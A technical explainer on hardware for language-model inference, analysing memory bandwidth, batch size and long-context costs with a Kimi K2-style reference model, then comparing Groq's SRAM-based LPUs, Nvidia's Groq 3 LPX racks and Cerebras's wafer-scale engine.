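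For now, memory limits Huawei more than the node does. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026 and expects the gap to narrow to 11 times in 2028 as Chinese production grows. Over the same period, it expects Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory to grow from nearly 3 times to 9 times, so the lower computing power of Huawei's chips will account for more of its disadvantage. Huawei's long-term plan is LogicFolding, which stacks layers of logic to fit more transistors into the same area without a newer node. Epoch AI doesn't expect the first Ascend chip of this kind before 2030.

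## Memory bandwidth, memory capacity and batch size

A processor from an older node calculates more slowly, but designers can give it the same memory as a newer one. Whether it then produces tokens as quickly depends on how many calculations the model needs for each byte the chip reads.

### The roofline rule

Engineers estimate the time for one step of a program with the roofline rule. A chip can read from memory and calculate at the same time, so the slower of the two activities sets the pace:

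step time = the larger of (bytes read / memory bandwidth) and (operations / peak speed)

A step is memory-bound if reading data from memory takes longer than the arithmetic, and compute-bound if the arithmetic takes longer. A roofline graph plots a chip's achievable speed against arithmetic intensity, the number of operations per byte read. The line slopes upwards until it reaches the chip's peak speed, then runs flat. The corner marks the chip's break-even intensity, which equals its peak speed divided by its memory bandwidth. Sharma (2025), in *AI Accelerators for Large Language Model Inference*, lists Nvidia's B200 at 2,200 trillion 16-bit operations and 8 trillion bytes per second, so it breaks even at 275 operations per byte. With 4-bit arithmetic, the break-even intensity of recent GPUs exceeds 1,000 operations per byte, according to Xie and colleagues.

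The rule gives a best case. *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) assumes that real programs on Nvidia's H100 sustain about 70% of the chip's peak arithmetic speed and 75% of its memory bandwidth.

Each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token. If a weight occupies p bytes and b requests share each read, the chip performs 2b/p operations per byte read. With 4-bit weights, that is 4 operations per byte for one request and 400 for a batch of 100. A B200 would reach its break-even intensity at about 69 requests if the model used all its weights for every token.

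Batching doesn't raise this figure for the KV cache, because every request adds its own cache to read along with its own arithmetic.

### The reference model

The reference model follows Kimi K2, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2 Base* lists 61 layers and 1 trillion weights, of which 32 billion are active for each token. Nearly every layer has 384 experts, of which the router selects 8 per token, plus one further expert that processes every token. NVIDIA's *Kimi-K2.6*, a catalogue page for a later version with files dated August 2026, lists the same totals, so models of this size are still in use.

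Each token needs 64 billion operations, at two per active weight. If every weight takes 4 bits, the model's weights total 500 GB, and the chip reads 16 GB per token for a single request. However, Moonshot compresses only the selectable experts to 4 bits in Kimi K2.5 and keeps most other weights at 16 bits. With that mix, the chip would read about 33 GB per token for a single request, but the total size would hardly change.

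Kimi K2 uses multi-head latent attention, which stores a compressed version of each token's keys and values. For each token, each of the model's 61 layers stores 512 numbers plus 64 that carry information about the token's position. At 16 bits per number, this comes to about 70 KB per token, or 7 GB for a session of 100,000 tokens.

Traffic from coding agents justifies assuming such a long context. Xie and colleagues collected anonymous records from tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor by building a proxy, a program that passes requests from an agent to a model. The sample holds about 432,000 requests and 80 billion tokens. The median input was about 96,300 tokens, and almost half of the requests exceeded 128,000. Many sessions started above 100,000 because system instructions, tool descriptions and other preparatory material were already in the context.

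Dividing the totals gives an average of about 185,000 tokens per request, nearly twice the median. An operator has to provide memory for the average request, which would need a 13 GB cache, so 7 GB per session is a fairly low estimate. The sample comes from one company's proxy and covers coding tools, so research agents' requests could be longer or shorter.

### The arithmetic of long contexts

The 64 billion operations cover only the weights. Attention also has to compare the new token with every earlier one, and latent attention saves memory at the price of more arithmetic. Each attention head, one of 64 parallel attention calculations in a layer, works directly on the compressed numbers, which are wider than an ordinary head's keys and values. Erdil gives the number of operations as

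4 × layers × heads × width × context length

For the reference model, this is 4 × 61 × 64 × 512 × 100,000, or about 800 billion operations per token. Attention therefore needs more than 12 times as much arithmetic as the weights. At any batch size, it performs about 114 operations per byte of cache, compared with about one for the original form of attention. Erdil points out that models with latent attention can become compute-bound in long contexts, which is unusual for language models.

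Moonshot's engineers took these memory reads into account. Shaowei Liu, who worked on the company's inference systems, explains that they copied the design of DeepSeek-V3 and changed a few settings. They raised the number of experts from 256 to 384, which increased the weights each device must read during decode by about 2.5 GB. They also cut the number of attention heads from 128 to 64, which reduced reads by 5 GB per device and halved the attention arithmetic. With 128 heads, the reference model would perform about 228 operations per byte of cache, close to the B200's break-even intensity.

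Newer models reduce the problem by using linear attention in most layers, which replaces the growing cache with a fixed-size summary. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with three linear layers for each conventional one. It handles a million tokens with about a quarter of the memory and computation of a fully conventional design. Kimi K3, from July 2026, has 69 linear layers and 24 with latent attention, according to *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026). If each of those 24 layers stores as much as a layer of K2, a 100,000-token session needs about 2.8 GB, less than it would on K2. But K3's 2.8 trillion weights would take up 1,400 GB at 4 bits, far more than K2's.

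### Expert routing in a batch

Erdil estimates how many experts a batch brings into use by treating each selection as random. With 8 of 384 experts in use per token, any given expert has a 47/48 chance of being idle for one token and a (47/48)^b chance of being idle for a whole batch of b. About 5.7 GB of the reference model's weights serve every token, and the selectable experts make up the other 494.3 GB, so the chip reads

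5.7 + 494.3 × (1 − (47/48)^b) gigabytes of weights per step.

| Batch size | Weights read (GB) | Weights read per token (GB) | Operations per byte of weights | KV caches read (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 16 | 4 | 7 |
| 8 | 82 | 10 | 6 | 56 |
| 32 | 248 | 7.8 | 8 | 225 |
| 128 | 467 | 3.6 | 18 | 900 |
| 512 | 500 | 1.0 | 66 | 3,600 |

Increasing the batch from 1 request to 32 only halves the weights read per token, because most added requests need additional experts. The savings become large only once the chip is reading nearly all the experts. By then the caches exceed the weights, which happens at about 40 sessions. Real requests don't select experts at random, and those about similar subjects may share experts more often than the formula assumes.

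### A GPU and a 14 nm chip with the same memory

Groq built its first inference chip at 14 nm. Sharma lists it at 188 trillion 16-bit operations per second, about a twelfth of the B200's speed. If a chip with this arithmetic speed had the B200's HBM (192 GB at 8 terabytes per second), its arithmetic and memory transfers would take equal time at 23.5 operations per byte, compared with 275 for the B200.

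Counting only the weights, the 14 nm chip would become compute-bound at a batch of about 180 and the B200 at about 2,150. The B200's batch size is about 31 times the earlier figure of 69, because each token uses only 32 billion of the trillion weights. Adding chips to share the model doesn't change either chip's figure, since it increases bandwidth and peak speed by the same factor. For short contexts, the 14 nm chip would therefore match the B200 in decode up to large batches.

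Long contexts change the result. With a context of 100,000 tokens, each new token takes 864 billion operations, including attention. The 14 nm chip is then compute-bound even with a single session, while the B200 stays memory-bound at every batch size. The table applies the roofline rule to eight chips of each kind and leaves out network delays.

| Sessions in the batch | Step time, eight B200s (ms) | Step time, eight 14 nm chips (ms) | Slowdown |
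|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.6× |
| 32 | 7.4 | 18 | 2.5× |
| 128 | 21 | 74 | 3.4× |

With 128 sessions, each user would get at most 47 tokens per second from the B200s and 14 from the 14 nm chips. The gap is a little over threefold, much smaller than the twelvefold difference in processor speed.

The full difference in compute speed appears during prefill. Reading a new 100,000-token input takes about 16,000 trillion operations, including attention. The eight B200s could finish this in about 0.9 seconds at peak speed, while the 14 nm chips would need about 11 seconds. An agent that keeps its cache between requests has to process only the new part of its context, but the cache occupies memory while the agent waits for a tool to finish.

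The 14 nm chip would need about 650 trillion operations per second, 30% of the B200's speed, to keep up in decode with 128 sessions. Alternatively, a model designer could choose a form of attention that needs less arithmetic, such as grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of keys and values. With eight heads per group and otherwise the same settings, the reference model would perform 8 operations per byte of cache. The cache would grow from 7 to 25 GB, but one 14 nm chip could read it in 3.1 milliseconds, compared with the 4.3 milliseconds it needs for the arithmetic in latent attention. The model would run faster on this chip but need 3.6 times as much memory for each session. An operator would have to retrain at least part of an existing model to make this change.

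### How much memory a chip can use

Eight B200s have 1,536 GB of memory. Loading the weights leaves about 1,040 GB, enough for 147 sessions of 100,000 tokens or about 80 sessions of the average length in the agent records.

More capacity lets more sessions share each reading of the weights, but the time it takes to read the memory limits the benefit. Erdil notes that an H100 takes about 24 milliseconds to read its whole 80 GB of memory. If it has to read everything for each token, no user can get more than about 41 tokens per second. An operator who wants higher speeds must leave some of the memory unread for each token, and gains nothing from having more. The B200 also takes 24 milliseconds to read its 192 GB. A chip with slower but larger memory can hold more sessions, but each will run more slowly if the operator fills it. Chips that keep everything in SRAM can read their whole memory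 almost instantly, so they run out of space before reading time becomes a limit.

### Network delays

The usual way to generate tokens faster than one chip can is to divide the weights among many chips, so that each reads a smaller part. But network delay grows with the number of chips, and beyond a certain number, adding more slows the model down.

Erdil calculates the shortest possible time per token at the best number of chips. For large models that use all their weights and short contexts, it is approximately

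3 × (L × r × t)^(2/3) × (W/B)^(1/3)

where L is the number of layers, r the number of exchanges per layer, t the delay of one message between chips, W the size of the weights in bytes and B the bandwidth of one chip. Doubling the bandwidth makes the model only 26% faster, while halving the network delay makes it 59% faster. Larger models also tend to have more layers. If the number of layers grows with the fourth root of the number of weights, the time per token grows with the square root of the model's size. Epoch AI published the cube root for bandwidth and the square root for model size as rules of thumb. The second agrees well with earlier measurements on Google's PaLM models: 4 milliseconds per token with 8 billion weights, 13 with 62 billion and 32 with 540 billion.

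Network delay also makes an older processor's weakness less noticeable. Erdil's full model assumes four exchanges per layer, each with a fixed delay of at least 6.8 microseconds on Nvidia hardware. Over 61 layers this adds up to 1.7 milliseconds per token, several times as long as either set of eight chips spends on reading and arithmetic for a single session. A user who had the machine to themselves would barely notice the difference between the two sets. With 128 sessions, the fixed delay is small compared with the time for reading and arithmetic.

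Erdil also compares three generations of Nvidia GPUs on Llama 3 70B, a model with 70 billion weights. The 12 nm V100 reaches at most 105 tokens per second, the 7 nm A100 reaches 132 and the H100 reaches 152. The V100 is about 30% slower than the H100 and needs 102 GPUs to reach its top speed, compared with 24 H100s. These calculated speeds ignore cost, and the V100 has slower memory and an older processor. At the rental prices Erdil assumes, 102 V100s cost $43 an hour and 24 H100s cost $50. The V100's low rental price probably reflects its age, so an operator couldn't expect the same price for newly made chips.

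Speculative decoding also uses spare arithmetic capacity. A small model proposes several tokens, and the large model checks them in a single step, keeping those before the first one it rejects. This doesn't change the statistical distribution of the output. Erdil estimates that the method roughly doubles the speed of Llama 3.1 405B at a similar cost, if the large model accepts 80% of the proposed tokens. The gain comes from doing more arithmetic each time the chip reads the weights. A chip from an older node has less spare arithmetic capacity, so it would probably gain less, especially in long contexts.

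### Separate chips for prefill and decode

An operator who already runs prefill and decode on different machines could also buy a different chip for each. In *SPAD*, Zhang, Ning and colleagues (2025) designed such a pair by changing a simulated H100. Halving its arithmetic units lengthened decode by only 22%, and cutting its memory bandwidth by 40% lengthened prefill by only 17%.

The prefill chip has nearly twice the H100's 16-bit arithmetic speed and replaces HBM with GDDR7, the cheaper memory used in graphics cards. The decode chip keeps the H100's HBM but has smaller caches and only 55% of the H100's arithmetic speed.

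| Simulated result | Prefill chip | Decode chip | H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic speed (trillion 16-bit operations per second) | 1,920 | 540 | 990 |
| Memory bandwidth (GB per second) | 2,048 | 3,352 | 3,352 |
| Die area (mm²) | 784 | 520 | 814 |
| Maximum power (W) | 596 | 507 | 700 |
| Cost of die and memory | 0.48 | 0.88 | 1 |
| Prefill performance | 1.08 | 0.69 | 1 |
| Decode performance | 0.80 | 0.97 | 1 |

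Zhang and colleagues then simulated whole clusters with request records from Microsoft. Clusters of specialised chips cost 19% to 41% less than the best clusters of existing chips and had 2% to 17% lower maximum power for the same performance. The savings were largest for code completion, which has long inputs and very short outputs, so it needs mostly prefill chips. When the model or the workload changed, the operator could reassign chips from one phase to the other and still save 11% to 43% of the hardware cost.

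The decode chip's die is 36% smaller than the H100's, but the chip costs only 12% less because HBM makes up about four fifths of its cost. Zhang and colleagues assume $9 per gigabyte for HBM and cite other estimates of $10 to $35. At those higher prices, the decode chip would save even less, and the prefill chip, which has no HBM, would save more. The cost estimates also exclude packaging, chip design and photomasks.

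Research agents would strain this design more than the simulated users did. The simulated users' median input was 1,500 tokens for code completion and 1,020 for conversation, compared with 96,300 in the agent records. The prefill chip can fall behind the H100 on inputs longer than about 12,000 tokens because its slower memory limits part of the attention calculation. Splitting the input into smaller pieces may help. Eight prefill chips could hold only about 35,000 tokens of cache for BLOOM, the older model in the main simulations, though a model with latent attention would need far less space.

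Zhang and colleagues assume a 4 nm process for both chips, but their division of the work also suggests a way to allocate scarce leading-edge silicon and HBM. Prefill needs fast arithmetic and can do without HBM, so it makes the best use of leading-edge silicon. Decode needs less arithmetic but a lot of HBM or equally fast memory, so its processor could be made on an older node.

The area estimates in *Defying Moore* imply that the decode chip would grow from 520 square millimetres to at most about 940 at 7 nm and 2,800 at 16 nm. The largest die a factory can print in one exposure is 858 square millimetres, according to Xie and colleagues. Caches grow less than logic, so the 7 nm version would probably fit on one die, while the 16 nm version might need three. But the design has about 160 operations per byte of bandwidth, twice what the reference model needs with 128 sessions of 100,000 tokens.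 A 16 nm chip for that work could therefore use roughly half as many arithmetic units, though each operation would take about three times as much energy as at 5 nm.

Using older GPUs for decode can raise the total cost. Zhang and colleagues also simulated clusters with H100s for prefill and A100s for decode, assuming that an A100 costs half as much as an H100. For conversation workloads, the cheapest mixed cluster cost 26% more than one with only H100s. The A100's balance of arithmetic and bandwidth suits decode better than the H100's, but the A100 has slower memory, and the cluster needed many more chips to respond in time.

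## Many small chips with on-chip memory: Groq

HBM accounts for most of the cost of the decode chip that Zhang and colleagues simulated. Groq, which the former Google engineer Jonathan Ross founded in 2016, designed a processor that uses no memory outside the die. This Language Processing Unit (LPU) keeps a model's weights, KV caches and all intermediate results in SRAM. Each LPU holds very little data, so Groq spreads each model over hundreds of them.

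### No caches and a fixed schedule

In a GPU, control circuits schedule the work while the program runs. Caches, which are small stores of recently used data, avoid some reads from HBM, so the time an operation takes depends on what the caches contain. An LPU has neither caches nor scheduling circuits. Groq's compiler, the program that translates a model into instructions for the hardware, fixes when and where every operation happens before the model runs.

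StorageReview's *NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX* (2026) explains that the chip's layout makes this possible. Strips of circuitry stand side by side across the die, and each either stores data, multiplies matrices, does simpler arithmetic or rearranges numbers. Data moves sideways through the strips in rows of 320 numbers, exactly one step per clock cycle, with no queues. The compiler can therefore work out when a row will reach any unit by adding or subtracting positions.

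The links between chips follow the same schedule. Groq's packets don't need the address that a router would read on an ordinary network, because the compiler has already set when each packet leaves and where it goes. The links also compensate for small differences between the chips' clocks. Hundreds of chips can therefore work in sync, and the compiler can treat them as a single large processor.

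Groq's compiler divides a model into stages and assigns each stage to a group of chips, which keep that stage's weights in their SRAM. Only intermediate results move between groups. While one group processes a token for one user, other groups can process tokens for other users.

Mixture-of-experts models fit a fixed schedule less well, because the router selects experts only as the model runs. According to More Than Moore's *NVIDIA Introduces Groq LP30 and LPX Nodes* (2026), Groq built the chip for convolutional neural networks, an older type of model used mostly on images, and later adapted it for language models.

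### The first chip

The first LPU has about 230 megabytes of SRAM with a bandwidth of about 80 terabytes per second, ten times that of Nvidia's B200. GlobalFoundries made it on a 14 nm process, according to *Groq Says It Can Deploy 1 Million AI Inference Chips* (The Next Platform) and *Nvidia* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2026). Consistent with this, *The Groq LPU Inference Engine 10x More Energy Efficient Than GPUs* (Raghavan, Arsovski and Maheshwari, 2024), a Groq white paper, says the company's chips are fabricated and assembled in North America.

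The chip is a working design that needs no EUV, HBM or advanced packaging. It also uses no DRAM, so its memory doesn't require EUV either. In November 2023 Ross told The Next Platform that Groq could deploy 100,000 chips within a year and a million within two, because it didn't have to compete for HBM or CoWoS.

The silicon in Groq's chips was cheap. SemiAnalysis puts the die at about 725 square millimetres and a wafer at probably less than $6,000. About 70 dies fit on a wafer, so each probably costs less than $90 before accounting for defects. A million dies would take about 14,000 wafers, but Groq probably made far fewer than a million. It had 54 megawatts of data centre capacity in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former Groq engineers sue board over $20 billion Nvidia deal*. At an assumed 200 watts per chip, that could power at most 270,000 chips.

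Groq's best-known deployment ran Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta with 70 billion weights, on 576 chips. SemiAnalysis describes a system of this size as eight racks, each with nine servers of eight chips. The system generated more than 300 tokens per second for each user, with 8-bit weights, 512-token inputs and 1,024-token outputs. Ross said a typical GPU system generated 10 to 30.

Reading 70 gigabytes of weights at 80 terabytes per second takes 0.9 milliseconds, even if the chips work one after another. At 300 tokens per second, each token takes 3.3 milliseconds, so most of the remaining delay must come from other work, such as passing results from chip to chip.

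The drawback was the number of chips. According to SemiAnalysis, Groq also used 576 chips for Mixtral, a smaller mixture-of-experts model that fits on a single H100 at low batch sizes.

### Where the energy figures come from

Patel and Singh put the energy use of the 70-billion-parameter deployment at about 1 to 3 joules per token. The Next Platform's 2023 article gives the same range, which it got from Groq along with a figure of 10 to 30 joules for Nvidia's GPUs. Their survey therefore adds no independent measurement.

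The Next Platform doubted Groq's figures and suspected that the company had meant joules per token per second. It also rejected the idea that a Groq system could cost a tenth as much as an Nvidia server, which sold for more than $400,000. If the Groq system cost about $40,000, each of its 576 chips would cost $69, including its share of the racks and network.

The range of 1 to 3 joules per token can't apply to a machine serving one user. At 300 tokens per second, the machine would draw only 300 to 900 watts in total, or less than 2 watts per chip. If each chip used 200 watts, the machine would draw 115 kilowatts, and a single user's tokens would take about 380 joules each.

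With many users, the top of the range is plausible. The machine has 132 gigabytes of SRAM, and the weights take up 70. Patel and Singh calculate that the KV cache of Llama 2 70B takes 1.3 gigabytes for a context of about 4,000 tokens, so a request of 1,536 tokens needs about 0.5 gigabytes. The remaining 62 gigabytes could hold about 120 such requests. If each ran at 300 tokens per second, the machine would use about 3.2 joules per token.

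Groq's figure for GPUs, 10 to 30 joules per token, implies a much more lightly loaded server. Eight H100s draw up to 5.6 kilowatts, so at that energy per token the whole server would produce only 190 to 560 tokens per second. At Ross's 10 to 30 tokens per second for each user, that is enough for about 19 users, although the server's memory has room for more than a thousand requests of this length. Much of the claimed tenfold advantage could therefore come from comparing a full Groq system with a lightly loaded Nvidia server.

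Raghavan and colleagues support the tenfold claim by comparing the energy needed to read data, which they put at about 6 picojoules per bit from HBM and 0.3 from on-chip SRAM. Reading the 560 billion bits in Llama 2 70B's weights therefore takes 3.4 joules from HBM and 0.17 from SRAM. But a GPU that serves 20 requests together reads the weights once for all of them, so its energy for reading weights also falls to 0.17 joules per token. SRAM then keeps its advantage only for data that requests can't share, mainly the KV cache.

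More Than Moore reached a less favourable conclusion than Groq did. It wrote that the shortage of SRAM made output per watt too low for a large installation, unless a specific customer wanted the speed.

### The reference model in SRAM

Larger models make the shortage of memory worse. The table compares the first LPU with Groq 3, a 4 nm successor that Nvidia now sells. The comparison uses the reference model, which has 500 gigabytes of weights and about 7 gigabytes of KV cache per session.

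| | First LPU | Groq 3 |
|---|---|---|
| SRAM per chip | 230 MB | 500 MB |
| Chips for the weights | 2,170 | 1,000 |
| Racks for the weights | 30 | 4 |
| Chips for one session's KV cache | 31 | 14 |
| Chips for 128 sessions' KV caches | 3,900 | 1,800 |

These counts assume that the chips can store 4-bit weights without expanding them. Groq 3 calculates with 8-bit numbers, and Nvidia plans to add its 4-bit format in a later version called LP35. If each weight took up 8 bits, storing the weights alone would take twice as many chips.

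Older logic is hardly a handicap here, because an operator who buys enough chips to get the required memory also gets more arithmetic capacity than decode can use. Together, the 2,170 processors have about 23 times the arithmetic speed of eight B200s. The previous section's 14 nm chip with HBM fell behind because each processor had to process so much data.

The network would be harder to build. In 2023, Groq's optical links could connect 264 chips directly, and larger systems needed switches that added delay. The company was preparing a version for 4,128 chips.

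Ma and Patterson concluded in January 2026 that "SRAM-only solutions are insufficient", because language models had outgrown on-chip memory. Their objection is about cost, since an operator can always add chips. Long contexts raise that cost, because each new 100,000-token session would occupy another 31 of Groq's first chips.

Patel and colleagues similarly argue that an LPU system serving many users produces tokens quickly for each user but few in total, because the weights take up most of the SRAM and leave little room for KV caches. They conclude that LPUs on their own are uneconomical at scale, although some customers will pay a high premium for speed.

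Adding ordinary DRAM solves the capacity problem but sacrifices much of the speed. NVIDIA lists 12 terabytes of DDR5 in each rack of Groq 3 chips, alongside 128 gigabytes of SRAM. Patel and colleagues report that each chip reaches the DDR5 through a helper chip, to which it has one 100-gigabit link. Together, the 256 links in a rack can carry about 3.2 terabytes per second, less than half the memory bandwidth of a single B200. Four racks would need about 70 milliseconds to read the caches of 128 sessions, compared with 14 milliseconds for eight B200s.

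### Nvidia's licence and the move to 4 nm

Nvidia took over most of Groq's engineering in December 2025, in a deal worth about $20 billion. According to Tom's Hardware, $17 billion was a licence fee and $3 billion was Nvidia stock for the engineers who moved. Ross also moved to Nvidia. The licence is non-exclusive. Nvidia didn't buy the company, and Patel and colleagues think competition authorities would probably have blocked a full acquisition.

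Nvidia seems to have valued Groq's team more than its existing design. In its accounts, Nvidia assigned $2.5 billion to the technology and $14.4 billion to goodwill, which it attributes mainly to the workforce and future development. Two former Groq engineers have sued the old board over how it divided the money, and the US Department of Justice is reportedly looking into the deal. Groq is now a cloud company that has stopped designing chips and plans to install Nvidia's version of Groq's technology.

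Groq had left the older node before the deal. It designed a second LPU for Samsung's 4 nm process, but Patel and colleagues report that the links between chips never reached their intended speed and that the chip never shipped. Nvidia skipped it and adopted the third design, Groq 3, also known as LP30. According to Nvidia, Groq 3 has 500 megabytes of SRAM with a bandwidth of 150 terabytes per second. It is a single die, close to the largest a factory can print, and needs no advanced packaging.

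Groq's first chip avoided all three bottlenecks, but Groq 3 avoids only two. It still uses no HBM, but it needs EUV because Samsung makes it on a 4 nm process, which is a trailing EUV node.

The new node also brought less memory than expected. In 2023 The Next Platform estimated that a 4 nm chip would cut the number of chips needed to run Llama 2 70B from 576 to about 100. But SRAM shrinks much less than logic, and each new chip has only 2.2 times as much memory as the old one. Matching the 576-chip system's 132 gigabytes takes about 265 Groq 3 chips.

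Manufacturing at Samsung was itself an advantage for Nvidia. Patel and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that Samsung's 4 nm process had spare capacity, unlike TSMC's 3 nm process, so Nvidia could produce LPUs without using any of its TSMC or HBM supply.

### Attention on GPUs, experts on LPUs

Nvidia sells the chips in a rack called Groq 3 LPX, which works alongside its Vera Rubin GPU racks. The GPUs calculate attention and keep the KV cache in HBM, while the LPUs hold the feed-forward layers, including all the experts. This addresses Ma and Patterson's objection because the KV cache does not take up SRAM.

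The division suits both chips because the feed-forward weights don't grow with the context. StorageReview calculates that they make up 95% to 99% of the weights in several leading open models, and 98.5% in Kimi K2.5. Four LPX racks can barely hold the reference model's feed-forward weights, at any context length. DeepSeek R1 has 669 billion feed-forward weights of one byte each, which need slightly more than five racks.

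Suppose a research agent has sent the reference model 100,000 tokens of code and logs. The GPUs run prefill and store the KV cache in HBM. The system then produces the next token as follows:

1. A GPU calculates attention for the first layer. It reads that layer's part of the cache, about 115 megabytes, and produces a list of roughly 7,000 numbers.
2. The router selects 8 of the layer's 384 experts, and the GPU sends the list over an Ethernet network to the LPUs that hold them.
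3. A helper chip receives the list and fits it into the LPUs' schedule. This is necessary because messages from GPUs don't arrive at fixed times. The helper is an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture.
4. The LPUs multiply the list by the experts' weights. One expert has about 44 million weights, or 22 megabytes at 4 bits, which an LPU can read in about 0.15 microseconds. A B200 would need about 2.8.
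5. The LPUs send their results back, and a GPU combines them and begins attention for the second layer.
6. After the last of the 61 layers, the software picks the token, adds it to the text and starts again.

Each token therefore crosses between the two kinds of chip about 120 times. At the 6.8 microseconds that Erdil assumes for a message between Nvidia GPUs, the crossings alone would take about 0.8 milliseconds and limit a user to roughly 1,200 tokens per second. To keep both kinds of chip busy, the software divides the requests into small groups, so that the GPUs work on one group while the LPUs work on another.

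The speedup depends on how much of the data read at each step is weights. Without LPUs, eight B200s running the reference model take 7.4 milliseconds per step with 32 sessions and 21 with 128. If LPUs held the feed-forward weights, the GPUs would read little more than the caches, which takes about 3.6 and 14 milliseconds. Ignoring network delay, the LPUs could therefore roughly double the speed with 32 sessions but increase it by only half with 128. The freed memory would also let the GPUs hold about 215 sessions instead of 147.

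ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA's Groq 3 LPU Accelerators for Heterogeneous AI Compute* (2026) reports that Nvidia's own curves follow the same pattern. Adding LPUs gives up to five times the performance at the highest speeds per user, but total output per watt falls as the LPUs take on more of the work. GPUs alone remain the most efficient choice where users can wait. Many research agents run for hours without anyone watching, so some operators might prefer the cheaper tokens from GPUs alone. Others would pay for speed because an agent's steps depend on one another and delays add up.

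LPUs can also help with speculative decoding by running the small model while the GPUs run the large one. Each side keeps its own KV cache, so only the proposed tokens have to cross between them.

### Measured speed and production

Nvidia presented the LPX rack at the Hot Chips conference in August 2026. ServeTheHome reports that the rack's 256 chips have a combined 40 petabytes per second of SRAM bandwidth and perform 315 quadrillion 8-bit operations per second. The fixed schedule also lets the system request current from its power supplies before a chip needs it, which reduces sudden voltage drops by 60%.

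The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis tested the system on Gemma 4 31B, an open model with 31 billion weights. With a 100,000-token context, it produced 3,400 tokens per second, four times as many as the nearest alternative, according to Nvidia. ServeTheHome believes the alternative was a Cerebras system. In its presentation, Nvidia also reported a decoding speed of 11,000 tokens per second for one rack on the same model.

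The test shows that an SRAM system can stay fast with the long contexts that research agents need. But Gemma's weights would fit in a quarter of a rack even at 8 bits each, while the reference model needs four full racks and far more traffic between chips. The test measured speed but not energy or cost. More Than Moore cites an analyst's estimate of 600 watts per chip but couldn't confirm it. At that power, the chips in four racks would draw about 610 kilowatts.

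Nvidia announced on 24 August 2026 that the LPX rack was in full production and that the cloud company Nebius was the first to adopt it. Kwon (2026) reported in *엔비디아, '삼성 생산' 추론칩 '그록3' 양산 돌입…네비우스 첫 고객* that the size of the purchase and the delivery schedule were not public.

Wang (2026), in *Samsung Foundry sees higher 4nm volumes as Nvidia ramps Groq 3*, estimates Samsung's production at about 10,000 wafers a month and expects more than 15,000 in 2027. At roughly 60 dies per wafer, 10,000 wafers would yield at most 600,000 chips a month, enough to hold the weights of 600 copies of the reference model. Wang also reports that Samsung's 4 nm capacity is now tight and its prices are rising, so the spare capacity it had in March may be gone.

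These chips supplement GPUs. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said at the company's conference in March that installations could contain up to 25% Groq chips. The rest would be mainly GPUs, which need EUV, HBM and advanced packaging. The next major LPU, LP40, will also need more of these scarce inputs. Patel and colleagues expect Nvidia to make it on TSMC's 3 nm process with a form of CoWoS packaging, and report plans to bond DRAM from SK Hynix directly to the processor.

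## One chip the size of a wafer: Cerebras

Groq spreads a model over hundreds of small chips, so the data for each token has to pass between chips many times. Cerebras avoids most of these transfers by not cutting the wafer into separate chips. Its processor, the Wafer-Scale Engine (WSE), is a square of silicon 21.5 centimetres wide. The third generation, the WSE-3, has 44 gigabytes of SRAM, as much as 191 of Groq's first chips or 88 Groq 3 chips.

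### How a wafer becomes one chip

A lithography machine prints a wafer in separate exposures, each with the same pattern. Strips called scribe lines run between the exposures, and manufacturers normally cut along them to separate the dies. Xie and colleagues explain that Cerebras instead runs wires across the scribe lines. The WSE-3 consists of 84 identical dies in a 12-by-7 grid. The wires at the edge of each die meet those of its neighbours, forming a mesh that carries data across the whole wafer.

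Cerebras (2026) writes in the prospectus for its stock-market listing in May that every earlier attempt to sell a wafer-sized chip had failed. Defects were one of the main obstacles. Makers of ordinary chips discard the dies that defects ruin, and for processors close to the maximum size, usually fewer than half the dies work. A wafer-sized chip will almost always contain defects, so it has to work despite them.

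Cerebras divides the WSE-3 into 970,000 very small cores and uses only 900,000 of them. Each core takes up about 0.05 square millimetres, so a defect disables a tiny part of the wafer instead of an entire die. To route data around the defective cores, Cerebras pays for a separate set of masks for the upper wiring layers of each batch of wafers. One set can serve a whole batch because wafers vary less within a batch than between batches.

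According to Xie and colleagues, nearly every wafer from TSMC ends up in a working system. Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* (2026) argues that the chip costs much more because working wafers are hard to produce. If Xie and colleagues are right, the extra money is spent on masks, not discarded wafers.

### Power and cooling

The WSE-3 draws about 25 kilowatts, as much as 36 H100s. It runs at about 1 volt, so the current is about 25,000 amperes. Carrying that much current sideways through a circuit board would waste a lot of power, so the current enters the wafer from behind. Eighty-four converters on the back of the board, one for each die, lower the voltage from 12 volts to 1.

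This averages about 54 watts per square centimetre of wafer. An H100 draws more for its size, about 86 watts per square centimetre of processor, although some of that power goes to its memory. The wafer is hard to cool mainly because it is so large. Silicon and circuit board expand at different rates as they warm up, and across 21.5 centimetres the difference is enough to crack a conventional package. Cerebras presses the wafer against a polished copper plate with liquid flowing through it, and the two can slide against each other as they expand. A flexible connector joins the wafer to the board.

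About 100 litres of coolant flow through the system every minute. If the coolant absorbs heat about as well as water, it warms by less than 4°C, which helps keep the wafer at an even temperature. The flow per kilowatt is nearly three times that in Nvidia's reference design for the GB200 NVL72, so the data centre needs larger pumps and pipes. The coolant also has to arrive at about 21°C, while an NVL72 accepts coolant at up to 45°C, so Cerebras's Oklahoma site has a large chiller plant. The wafer's 25 kilowatts don't include the electricity for chillers, which Nvidia racks can do without for more of the year.

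### The advertised speed and the usable speed

Cerebras advertises 125 petaFLOPS for the WSE-3, or 125 quadrillion 16-bit operations per second. This figure includes multiplications by zero, which the chip detects and skips because the result is always zero. Cerebras assumes that seven of every eight numbers are zero and counts all eight multiplications, although the chip performs only one.

Without that assumption, the speed is an eighth of the advertised figure, about 15.6 petaFLOPS. Xie and colleagues use this "dense" figure for comparisons because it is the speed developers get. Most of a language model's weights aren't zero unless its developer deliberately makes them zero. Nvidia also advertises figures that count skipped operations, but it assumes that only half the numbers are zero.

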